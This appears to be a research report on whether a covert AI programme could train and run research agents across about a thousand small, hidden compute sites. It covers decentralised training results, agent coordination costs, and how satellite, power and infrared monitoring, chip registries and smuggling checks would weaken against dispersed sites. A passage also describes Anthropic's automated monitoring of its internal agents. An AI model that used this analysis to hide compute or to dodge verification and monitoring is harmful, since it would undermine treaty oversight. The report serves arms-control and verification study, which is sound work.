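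Ruan and colleagues made a more direct comparison, though mainly of speed. They trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters with rollouts from up to four regions in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific. They sent only the changed weights, which made updates 79 times smaller for the 8-billion-parameter model. Their system came within 8.91 per cent of the speed of an ideal single data centre with fast links, and they report no loss of accuracy. Links between regions typically carry 1 to 10 gigabits a second, at least ten times the 100 megabits a second in the example, but the 8-billion-parameter model's update of about 200 MB would take only 16 seconds to send even at the slower speed.

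Companies already do something similar at full scale. Ruan and colleagues cite a report by Cursor, which makes programming software, on training its 1.04-trillion-parameter model Composer 2. The job spanned three regions with AI chips and four with ordinary processors because no single region had room for all of it. Cloud regions are far larger than the sites in the example, so Composer 2 is evidence that the loop works over long distances but not that it works with small sites. Prime Intellect's successor model, INTELLECT-3, was trained in a larger but centralised run. Epoch AI takes its success as a sign that larger decentralised runs will follow. The run could equally mean that a company committed to decentralised training still found one location more practical.

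Reinforcement learning could probably continue under communication limits that would stop conventional training, but nobody has shown in a controlled comparison that it would produce an equally good model at frontier scale.

### Local steps, averaging and compression

Reinforcement learning starts from a pre-trained model, which has already been trained to predict very large amounts of text. During pre-training, the sites have to exchange gradient updates. Low-communication methods make this possible over slow links by having each site train alone for a while between exchanges.

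In DiLoCo, the method that Sarbakysh and Moskvin used in their attempt to get around a traffic limit, every site starts with the same parameters θ. Each site then trains its own copy on its own share of the data for H steps, the local steps. Site m ends up with parameters θ_m, and the M sites average the differences:

Δ = (1/M) × [(θ − θ_1) + (θ − θ_2) + … + (θ − θ_M)]

DiLoCo applies Δ to θ with momentum, which carries over part of the previous rounds' changes. This produces a much better model than simply subtracting Δ from θ, which would give the plain average of all the copies. All sites then continue from the new shared parameters. If H is 100, they exchange data once where conventional training would do so 100 times. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so their average becomes less useful the longer they train alone and the more copies there are.

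Developers can also compress what the sites send. Volunteers trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, over the internet. Each participant divided its changes into blocks of 4,096 values and sent only the 64 largest from each block (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Each value sent took 2 bits and its position in the block another 12, so a block shrank from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. The participant added whatever it did not send to its changes in the next round, so small changes still arrived, but later.

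Every site in such a scheme must store a complete copy of the model and the extra values used to train it. A common setup stores the working weights, the gradients, a 32-bit copy of the weights and two running averages, which together take about 16 bytes per parameter. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, enough for at most about 80 billion parameters. A small site could run a trillion-parameter model but train only one less than a tenth as large. Covenant-72B is close to this limit. Each of its participants needed at least eight B200 chips, equivalent to about 18 H100s, which is slightly above the registration threshold in the MIRI draft.

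Splitting the model between sites would avoid the memory limit. Pluralis Research, another start-up, has trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way by compressing intermediate results up to 100 times, according to Epoch AI. One of the example's sites could hold a model ten times as large on its own.

### Published pre-training runs

The best-controlled evidence comes from Google. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) divide the chips into groups that never wait for one another. They split the model's parameters into 24 fragments, and each group exchanges one fragment per step with a central synchroniser, so traffic is steady rather than bursty. The synchroniser averages whatever fragments have arrived, giving less weight to groups that have processed less text. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a post by Douillard (2026) on Google DeepMind's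 website, also reports a test on a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion | 2 to 12 billion |
| Participants | up to 14 | up to 20 at a time, at least 70 in all | usually 8 groups of chips; four regions for the largest model |
| Local steps per exchange | 100 | 30 | 24 for each fragment |
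| Reported communication time | 8.3 minutes per 38 of computing | 70 seconds per 20 minutes of computing | overlaps with computing |
| Comparison with conventional training | similar to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that took similar computing | mixed results against two older models | 64.1 per cent on benchmarks against 64.4 |

In one test, Google trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens twice, once in eight groups and once conventionally. The model averaged 69.8 per cent on text benchmarks after training in eight groups and 70.1 per cent after conventional training, and its scores on image benchmarks were equally close. Only the training method differed, so the very small gap is a fair measure of the loss at that size. However, the groups shared Google's data-centre network, and the hardware failures in the tests were simulated. Douillard reports that training across eight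 data centres required 0.84 gigabits a second in simulation, compared with 198 for conventional training. The real 12-billion-parameter run used links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Even the simulated requirement is eight times the bandwidth of a site in the example.

When a group drops out under this design, the others continue, and the missing group can catch up later from the shared parameters. Inspectors who closed one site would therefore slow the run without ending it.

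Lidin and colleagues called Covenant-72B the largest run of its kind in March 2026. It was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens and scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.5 for the conventionally trained K2 and 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, from 2023. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6, behind K2 at 82.9 and LLaMA-2-70B at 84.3. After further training for conversation, it solved 63.9 per cent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 79.0 for K2. The scores show that a scattered run can produce a model roughly on a par with a good open one of 2023. They don't isolate the effect of scattering the chips, because the three models were trained on different data, and LLaMA-2-70B was trained on almost twice as much as Covenant-72B.

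The communication figures for Covenant-72B are inconsistent. Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds of communication per round, with download speeds of at most 500 megabits a second. Each compressed contribution is about 2 GB, and a participant downloads those of up to 19 others. Downloading the total of about 37 GB would take ten minutes at 500 megabits a second. The connections were probably several times faster than stated, unless the reported speed should be in megabytes. At the stated speed, the chips would have spent about two-thirds of their time computing, instead of the reported 94.5 per cent.

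By the same calculation, this scheme would not extend to 1,000 sites, because each would have to download 2 TB per round, which takes 44 hours at 100 megabits a second. A central synchroniser would avoid this by averaging the contributions and sending each site only the result. But each contribution contains a different selection of values, so the average of 1,000 would contain a change for almost every parameter and would need compressing again before it was sent. None of the pre-training runs in the table had more than 20 participants at a time.

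### The gap to frontier scale

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralised pre-training runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1,000 times less than frontier models such as Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within that range, at about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, so it was a larger advance in model size than in compute. Under the MIRI draft, a run of this size would need the inspectors' approval but would fall below the 10^24 FLOP threshold for an outright ban.

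Decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible but doubts that the trends will hold, mainly because decentralised projects are unlikely to attract enough hardware this decade. The largest active network it found achieved 9 × 10^17 operations a second, about 300 times less than a frontier data centre.

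This reasoning is less reassuring about a covert programme, which would own its chips rather than rely on volunteers. At the 30 per cent utilisation that Epoch AI assumes for the frontier data centre, 16,000 H100-equivalents would perform about 10^19 operations a second. They would be ten times as powerful as the largest volunteer network, but only a thirtieth as powerful as one frontier data centre.

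Splitting the programme's training across many sites would require more computing than training at a single site. Epoch AI calculates from experiments by Charles and colleagues that going from one DiLoCo participant to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computing. It extrapolates that 10,000 participants would need six times as much computing as a single data centre to get the same result. By the same rule, 1,000 sites would need nearly four times as much. A training run of 10^24 FLOP that would take 17.5 hours at a single site with 16,000 chips would take almost three days of computing if those chips were split among 1,000 sites, plus time for communication. No experiment has come close to testing this rule at 1,000 sites.

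### Working without a central trainer

A covert programme that copied INTELLECT-2's division of labour would still need a large site. With 4.5 times as much computing for rollouts as for training, the trainer would have about 2,900 of the 16,000 H100-equivalents and draw around 3 megawatts. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could find a data centre of that size. The trainer might need a smaller share of the chips in practice, because chips do fewer operations per hour when writing text than when training. But it would still be larger than an ordinary site, because training a trillion-parameter model at 16 bytes per parameter takes 16 TB of memory, which is the capacity of 200 H100s. The trainer would also be the only site that exchanges data with all the others, directly or through relays.

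Several trainers could share the work. Miahi and Belilovsky combined local steps with reinforcement learning and believe they were the first to show that this works for language models. They sent only the changes large enough to register at 16 bits, which cut each trainer's contribution from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model, with results as good as DiLoCo's in tests on mathematics problems. But sending each contribution still takes more than two minutes at 100 megabits a second, and each trainer needs all the memory that training requires.

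*Sharing is Caring* (2025), by the AI team of the start-up Gensyn, describes a scheme with no central trainer. Each participant trains its own model and shares rollouts with the others, which can learn from them even if their models differ. Thousands of machines took part in a public demonstration. The participants exchange no weights, so traffic stays as low as for text, but the developer ends up with many separately trained models instead of one good one, none of them larger than a single site can train. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* keeps a common model but replaces exact averaging with approximate mixing between sites. In tests with models of up to a billion parameters, training progress was comparable to DiLoCo's or closely matched it.

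The simplest option is to collect only findings and code. The sites then receive the model once and never need new weights, stale rollouts do not matter, and a 16-chip site can use the full trillion-parameter model. The drawback is that the model itself never improves, so the agents get better at research only through better tools and one another's notes. INTELLECT-2's small gains suggest that more reinforcement learning might add little to a model that has already had a lot of it, but that is a single run on mathematics and programming, and research agents could have more to learn.

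Findings can also include better training methods, which might be worth more than further reinforcement learning on the old model. A description of a new method fits in a few pages and is easy to send. But the developer would still have to train a new model to benefit from it, either in a large data centre, where inspectors might review the code, or across its own small sites, which could hold only a much smaller model.

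## Observed costs of coordinating many research agents

Sites that exchange only findings and code need very little bandwidth, but someone still has to combine a thousand streams of findings into progress on the same problem. A factory that doubles all its inputs can make at least twice as many goods. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling research inputs doesn't guarantee twice the progress, because two teams may make the same discovery and the second copy is worth almost nothing.

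### Parallel and sequential research

Some research tasks split easily. To find the best learning rate for a training method (how far the parameters move at each step), agents can test 1,000 values at 1,000 sites, because no test needs the result of another. Replications of published work also split easily, and agents have become good at them. In CORE-Bench, a model must reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the maximum score fifteen months later.

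Other tasks have to wait for earlier results. An agent can't choose a sensible follow-up experiment until it has seen the result of the last one. Within a training run, too, every step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. Trammell calls this the serial depth of experiments. More chips let a developer run more experiments in parallel, but they cannot remove the waiting within each one.

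Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for programs running on several processors, shows how much such waiting costs. If a share s of the work is sequential and the rest divides perfectly among N sites, the speed-up is

S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose a project would take one site 100 days, and ten of those days are sequential work that can't be split between sites. A hundred sites would finish it in 10.9 days and 1,000 sites in 10.1, so the extra 900 sites would save less than a day. If only 1 per cent of the work were sequential, 1,000 sites would be about 91 times as fast as one site, rather than 9.9 times. Nobody knows what percentage of AI research is sequential, and Trammell writes that researchers have barely studied how well it can run in parallel.

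The law describes how much sooner a single project ends. A developer could instead give each site its own project, but would be limited by the number of worthwhile projects that don't overlap. Economists express the overlap with a "stepping-on-toes" parameter, λ. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), progress rises with research effort to the power of λ, so doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress whenever λ is below 1. For illustration, a thousandfold increase in effort would speed up progress about 32 times if λ were 0.5 and about 250 times if λ were 0.8.

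Trammell thinks even this is too generous, because the formula lets progress become arbitrarily fast if the developer adds enough researchers. In his model, useful effort can't exceed what current tools for dividing, coordinating and recombining work can absorb. He expects the switch from people to agents to raise that limit sharply and all at once, since new agents can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can read one another's logs. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

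### What distance adds

All of this coordination overhead also arises when the agents run on 16,000 chips in a single building. To judge small sites, one has to compare them with one data centre running the same agents and see how much overhead the distance between sites adds.

Splitting the agents across sites adds very little delay if the sites are in constant contact, because findings are mostly text. The delay matters if the sites communicate only at intervals. Suppose the ten sequential days in the example consist of 20 steps, each of which needs results from other sites. If the sites exchange findings once a day, each step waits half a day on average for those results, and the project takes about 20 days instead of ten. The speed-up falls from 9.9 to 5 with the same chips and agents.

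Infrequent contact also lets the sites' code and data drift apart. Two sites can compare their results only if they used the same data and the same version of the test, and agents that edit separate copies of a program for a week must then reconcile their changes. Agents lose track of one another's work even when they work closely together. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 34 per cent for how much agents' information about a task still overlaps after ten interactions.

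A shared list of who is trying what would prevent much of the duplicated work and use almost no bandwidth, provided that every site keeps it current. Frequent contact therefore reduces delay, divergence and duplication. It also makes each site depend on a regular connection to the others, which investigators who found one site could follow to find the others.

Repairs take longer at scattered sites, no matter how often the sites communicate. A site with 16 H100s usually has them in two machines, each with eight chips and 640 GB of memory. If one machine fails, the other can't hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, so the site can't run the model until someone arrives with a replacement. In a data centre of 16,000 chips, the same failure would idle eight chips, and a technician with spare parts would be in the building.

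### Controlled comparisons of one agent and several

The published experiments vary how agents communicate but not how far apart they are. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (the newest were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Every configuration had the same tools, instructions and total budget, so each team member could take fewer steps than a single agent.

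In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers at the end without checking them. Sites that only reported to a collector would work similarly. In another kind, a coordinating agent handed out subtasks and checked the results. The table gives the change in average score relative to a single agent.

| Task | Separate agents | Agents with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
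| Financial analysis | +57% | +80.8% |
| Finding information across many websites | −35% | +0.2% |
| Routine office work | −11% | −1.2% |
| Command-line tasks, including some model training | +2% | −19% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | −70% | −50.3% |

On a sixth benchmark, which involves repairing faults in real software, every kind of team did 2 to 15 per cent worse than a single agent.

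The financial questions suited teams because the agents could search news, company filings and other sources at the same time. With a coordinator, the average score rose from 0.349 to 0.631. The Minecraft tasks are sequential. A single agent could make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the object. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting job was necessary, and used up its budget on messages.

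Teams whose agents worked separately needed 58 per cent more communication and processing than a single agent, and teams with a coordinator needed 285 per cent more. Separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, measured by the extra work they caused, while coordinated agents amplified them only 4.4 times. The share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3. Adding agents tended to reduce scores on tasks that a single agent already solved more than 45 per cent of the time, which suggests that better models will need teams less often for this kind of work.

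These results are better evidence of how a task's structure affects performance than of how well agents would work across a thousand sites. Kim and colleagues divided a fixed budget among agents, whereas a covert developer would add chips that a single agent could not use. The tasks are also far shorter than a research project, two of the six benchmarks used only 20 examples per configuration, and their statistical model explains 37 per cent of the variation in scores.

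Later comparisons broadly agree. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) increased the number of agents on software projects but kept the models and instructions the same. Efficiency did not rise in proportion to the number of agents, though a structured division of work controlled some of the overhead. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026), which tests six multi-agent systems against a common controller on ten benchmarks, cites earlier evidence that a single well-equipped agent can compete with a team. It also cites work by Li and colleagues, who improved scores on several benchmarks by having a model answer each question many times and taking a vote. Scattered sites could do this with almost no communication, but only for questions whose answers can be counted and compared.

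### Review and judgement in practice

Anthropic already runs far more agents than these experiments did. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which reports figures the company published in September. By comparison, the 1,000 sites in the earlier example could run about 115,000 agents working with long texts. Anthropic's model Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, but did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas measured.

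Anthropic checks the agents mostly by machine. An automatic monitor examines every action before it takes effect. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of the most serious. So an organisation can supervise tens of thousands of agents with very little human attention per agent, at least when looking for dangerous behaviour. The company's figures don't measure how much research the last 10,000 agents added. The agents also worked on one company's platform and with its staff, advantages that scattered sites would lack.

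Checking the quality of the work takes more time. By June 2026, human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Amdahl's law predicts this when one stage of a process speeds up and the next does not.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) reports on a company that ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. Human reviewers did not get faster, and the company kept up by sending work around them. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Changes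 written by AI took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

Similar figures come from outside that company. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code.

A developer running a covert programme would face this shortage sooner because it would want to employ few people. If each of 1,000 sites sent one report a day and a person needed ten minutes to read each one, the reading would occupy about 21 people full-time, who would also learn what the programme was doing. The developer could have agents read the reports, as the company in He and colleagues' study partly did, but progress would then depend on how well agents judge research.

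The best direct test of whether AI agents can do open-ended research is not encouraging for the developer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, further credit for experiments and full access to the internet. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of their papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

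The failures occurred mainly in the sequential part of the work. The agents started with sensible ideas, tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. AI reviewers repeatedly told them that the papers were not good enough, and they responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, so more computing would not have helped them. A thousand copies of the same agent might well have abandoned the same ideas at about the same point.

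A second test on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different control software, reproduced nearly all of these failures. However, the study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI system had written what they were reading. The results describe performance in mid-2026 and don't establish a firm limit, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the study with newer models.

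Agents do much better when a program can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues list several such cases. In one, an automated search for faster ways to train a small language model reportedly beat its human baseline. In another, parallel agents improved a method for training strong models under the supervision of weaker ones. A developer can run many attempts at such tasks and keep the best, so spreading the work across sites does little harm. But the possible gains can be limited. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that a program that already uses chips at 50 per cent efficiency can at most become twice as fast, however many agents work on it.

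### How much research needs experiments

The methods that agents propose must be tested, and critics of the small-sites argument hold that the decisive tests need large clusters. Laboratories do spend most of their research computing on work other than training their final models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of the training runs behind released models with three companies' total spending on research and development (R&D) computing.

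| Company | Period | R&D computing | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. The shares are approximate, partly because Epoch AI based the OpenAI figure on press reports of investor documents, which included projections for the last months of 2024. The table also shows spending rather than computing operations, and chips tend to sit idle more during experiments than during a final training run.

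Using 16,000 H100s for a year would cost about $280 million at $2 per H100-hour, which Epoch AI gives as a typical price. The hypothetical programme would thus have more research computing than MiniMax or Z.ai had, and about 6 per cent as much as OpenAI had in 2024. Denain and Wu explain that companies behind the frontier can skip many experiments by copying what has worked for the leaders, although their three cases are too few to confirm this. A covert programme would lack that advantage if an agreement had stopped the leaders, because it would have nobody new to copy.

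The breakdown doesn't show how large the experiments were, which matters most for small sites. A laboratory could have spent the same money on thousands of small tests or on a few rehearsals for the final run. Cunningham and colleagues also found no public data on the share of computing that goes to running research agents, though they quote a July 2026 OpenAI statement that coding by its own models took up 100 times as large a share of research computing as six months before.

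### Can research labour replace experimental computing?

In economics, the elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, adding agents could keep speeding up research even if the computing power for experiments stays fixed. If σ is close to 0, extra agents achieve almost nothing without extra experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, labour and computing are strong substitutes, but when they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ was near 0. Their data on wages and research computing were limited, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

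Values in between still impose a ceiling. A common formula for research output Y from experimental computing K and labour L, with equal weights, is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If ρ is −0.2, which corresponds to σ of about 0.83, the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows. Output then approaches K × 2^5, or 32 times the starting level when K and L both start at 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a similar maximum for this value, about 30 times the current pace, even with unlimited superhuman researchers. A covert programme could still speed up its research considerably by adding labour under such a ceiling, but would gain almost nothing if σ were near 0.

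Greenblatt gives a rougher estimate in *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, based on guesses and a few poll questions. He thinks researchers at AI companies would work about 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the computing power, once they had adapted. By that rule, cutting OpenAI's 2024 budget to the example's $280 million would slow its researchers about threefold.

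These estimates concern the total amount of experimental computing, which stays the same when a developer spreads 16,000 chips over 1,000 sites. Spreading the chips does change the size of the largest experiment that can finish in a useful time. The table below uses the chip speed assumed for the MIRI agreement. The model sizes follow from the common rule of training on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Size of experiment | Parameters of the model trained | One site of 16 H100s | 16,000 H100s together |
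|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 3 billion | 17.5 hours | 1 minute |
| 10^22 FLOP | 9 billion | 7.3 days | 10 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 billion | 73 days | 1.75 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | 91 billion | 2 years | 17.5 hours |

Splitting small experiments across sites hardly affects how long they take. 1,000 sites can complete 1,000 tests of 10^21 FLOP in 17.5 hours, and a single cluster with the same total compute would take about as long. A test of 10^23 FLOP, however, takes a small site more than two months. If the next decision depends on the result, the wait is part of the sequential share in Amdahl's law, and running other tests at more sites cannot shorten it. The sites could instead train the model jointly using low-communication methods, but this would require extra computing and much more network traffic than sharing findings and code.

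### Whether small experiments transfer to large models

The developer could avoid this problem by doing all its experiments at small scale and relying on the results to hold for larger models. Some evidence supports this approach. About half of the innovations in Barnett's analysis of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took no more computing to develop than the amount in the first row of the table. Cunningham and colleagues also note that measured capability has risen at a nearly constant rate with each tenfold increase in training computing, over many such increases. This regularity makes it easier to extrapolate from small runs.

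The main evidence on the other side comes from Gundlach and colleagues, whose results Cunningham and colleagues report. For pre-training, better methods reduced the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at frontier scale. Over three years, that compounds to a factor of 3.4 at small scale and nearly 16 at the frontier. Anyone who tested those methods only on small models would have missed most of their value and might have discarded some of them.

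Economists usually calculate a model's capability by multiplying the quality of the methods, A, by the training compute, T. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability is min(A, T) × T, so better methods stop helping once A reaches T. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further to 100 adds nothing. A covert programme in this position could collect better methods without benefiting from them until it had a larger cluster.

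The same paper gives a reason to doubt that this holds for AI research in general. Companies expected to have more computing every year, so they looked for methods that would work well at large scale and had little reason to look for others. Researchers confined to small clusters might look for, and find, methods that work well there. Telling the two explanations apart would require experiments that start with a fixed, small amount of computing and run long enough to show whether progress stalls. Cunningham and colleagues propose a related test, in which laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing for experiments, and suggest using AI agents in place of people to make it cheaper.

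## Case records on hidden chips and small facilities

A site with 16 H100s needs 73 days to run one experiment of 10^23 FLOP. A research programme using such sites would probably have to stay hidden for years, and its developer would first have to obtain thousands of chips without attracting attention. Nobody is known to have searched for such a programme. The closest evidence comes from export-control cases, attempts to find data centres from public information, and about 50 years of nuclear inspections.

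### What each method responds to

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect forbidden training runs or data centres, grouped by the permission each requires. A state can use satellites, customs data and informants on its own, but it needs the other country's consent for inspections and manufacturers' cooperation for tracking features in chips. For small sites, it is more useful to group the methods by what makes them likely to succeed.

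| Method | What raises the chance of detection | Effect of splitting 16,000 chips among 1,000 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images, power monitoring | the size of each site | the signal from each site is 1,000 times weaker |
| Chip registries, customs data, purchase and financial records | the total number of chips, and partly the size of each order | the total stays the same |
| Informants, interviews and spying | the number of people who know something | people have to install and maintain chips in many more places |
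| Inspections | the number of sites and the quality of the leads | there are more sites to come across, but less evidence at each |

If the developer rents its chips instead of buying them, the relevant records are the cloud provider's customer checks.

### Power and heat

A published figure for 100,000 H100s is about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. This is slightly more than the 1 kilowatt assumed in the earlier comparison of one site with a thousand. It is close to the 1.2 kilowatts implied by Scher and Thiergart, who put 5,000 H100s at about 6 megawatts. For the two versions of the example, it gives

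16,000 × 1.3 kW = 20.8 MW at one site

16 × 1.3 kW = 20.8 kW at each of 1,000 sites

Scher and Thiergart compare their 6 megawatts to the consumption of about 5,500 American homes. At that rate, the single site uses as much electricity as 19,000 homes, and each small site uses as much as 19 homes. The whole programme draws 21 megawatts whether it runs at one site or many, which is far too little to stand out in a large country's electricity demand.

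Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a small site also gives off only about 21 kilowatts of heat. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed data centres because the heat of so many processors is difficult to mask, an argument that applies to large installations. Power meters, infrared images and visual searches for cooling equipment all depend on how much power a site uses, so they are likely to fail together at a small site. Wasil and colleagues also warn that coarse energy measurements may catch only large violations, and that remote methods become weaker when a developer distributes its computing over smaller sites.

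More efficient chips will make the problem worse. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. Ten megawatts can power about 7,700 H100s today. If that trend continues, the same ten megawatts could power nearly 20,000 H100-equivalents using chips two years newer. The 16,000 H100-equivalents in the example would then draw about 8 megawatts in a single building. An inspectorate that set its search threshold in megawatts would have to keep lowering it to find the same amount of computing.

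### How well public surveys cover smaller data centres

There is little public evidence on smaller data centres. The most direct test is Joshua Clymer's satellite-image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four sites are too few to show what share of smaller data centres a careful survey would find. A classifier that could find half of them would still miss all four about 6 per cent of the time.

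Planning and grid permits can reveal sites that images miss, but they mostly record new construction and large electricity connections. They therefore cover a 5-megawatt data centre much better than a few servers in an existing building. A permit survey might find many of the sites between 1 and 10 megawatts and almost none at 21 kilowatts, though no published count confirms either guess.

Finding a data centre also doesn't show that it holds AI chips. Scher and Thiergart say there are about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and cite an estimate that more than 80 per cent of data-centre electricity goes to computing other than AI. If inspectors lowered the threshold to 5 megawatts, they would have hundreds or thousands of candidates to check, including some that run classified government networks.

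This is one reason Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, open sources and inspections of suspected sites only as supplements to a verification regime. They add that such methods can still help indirectly, because a state that goes to great lengths to hide a building from satellites usually needs specialised contractors, any of whom could become an informant.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

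Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and a large illegal trade has developed. The trade shows how many chips can disappear from official channels while journalists, companies and prosecutors are looking for them.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for each uncertain quantity many thousands of times and records the range of totals. The model covers two routes, one with many small purchases through shell companies and one with larger purchases through companies that pose as cloud providers. CNAS took inputs such as the number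 of front companies and the size of orders from press reports where it could. It describes the result as an extrapolation from known cases.

As a separate check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Neither method shows where the chips went after the sale.

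Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers the period through 2025 and arrives at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways:

- From the export side, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted them for false allegations and for chips that may never have reached China, and then scaled the result up for cases that nobody had detected. The median was 530,000.
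- From the Chinese side, it multiplied the estimated number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, and added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. The median was 700,000.

The two results agree fairly well, but the export-side figure depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25 per cent, so each chip in a confirmed case represents roughly four smuggled chips. It gives the 90 per cent range as 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note. The rate is an assumption based partly on figures for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent), not a measurement of chip smuggling, so it provides little evidence of how well a treaty would work.

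Smugglers have already moved far more than the 16,000 chips the example programme needs. The median estimate is enough for about 41 such programmes, and the low estimate is enough for 18. This doesn't show that a covert developer could collect 16,000 chips unnoticed, because many of the smuggled chips went to commercial buyers who made little effort to hide.

The known cases also vary greatly in size. Two of the twelve diversions on Epoch AI's list account for almost 90 per cent of the computing power. In the larger, US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. At the other end, one student carried six chips. Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* found between 70 and 100 dealers, many of whom sold a few dozen or a few hundred chips at a time. The list of cases can't show whether small shipments make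 up a minor part of the trade or investigators rarely find them.

### From a missing chip to a location

Investigators who learn that someone diverted a chip still have to find it. The Supermicro indictment, for example, explicitly alleges that equipment worth $510 million, about a fifth of the total, reached China. Epoch AI reads other passages as suggesting that prosecutors believe at least half arrived. But the public allegations don't identify the buildings where the chips are.

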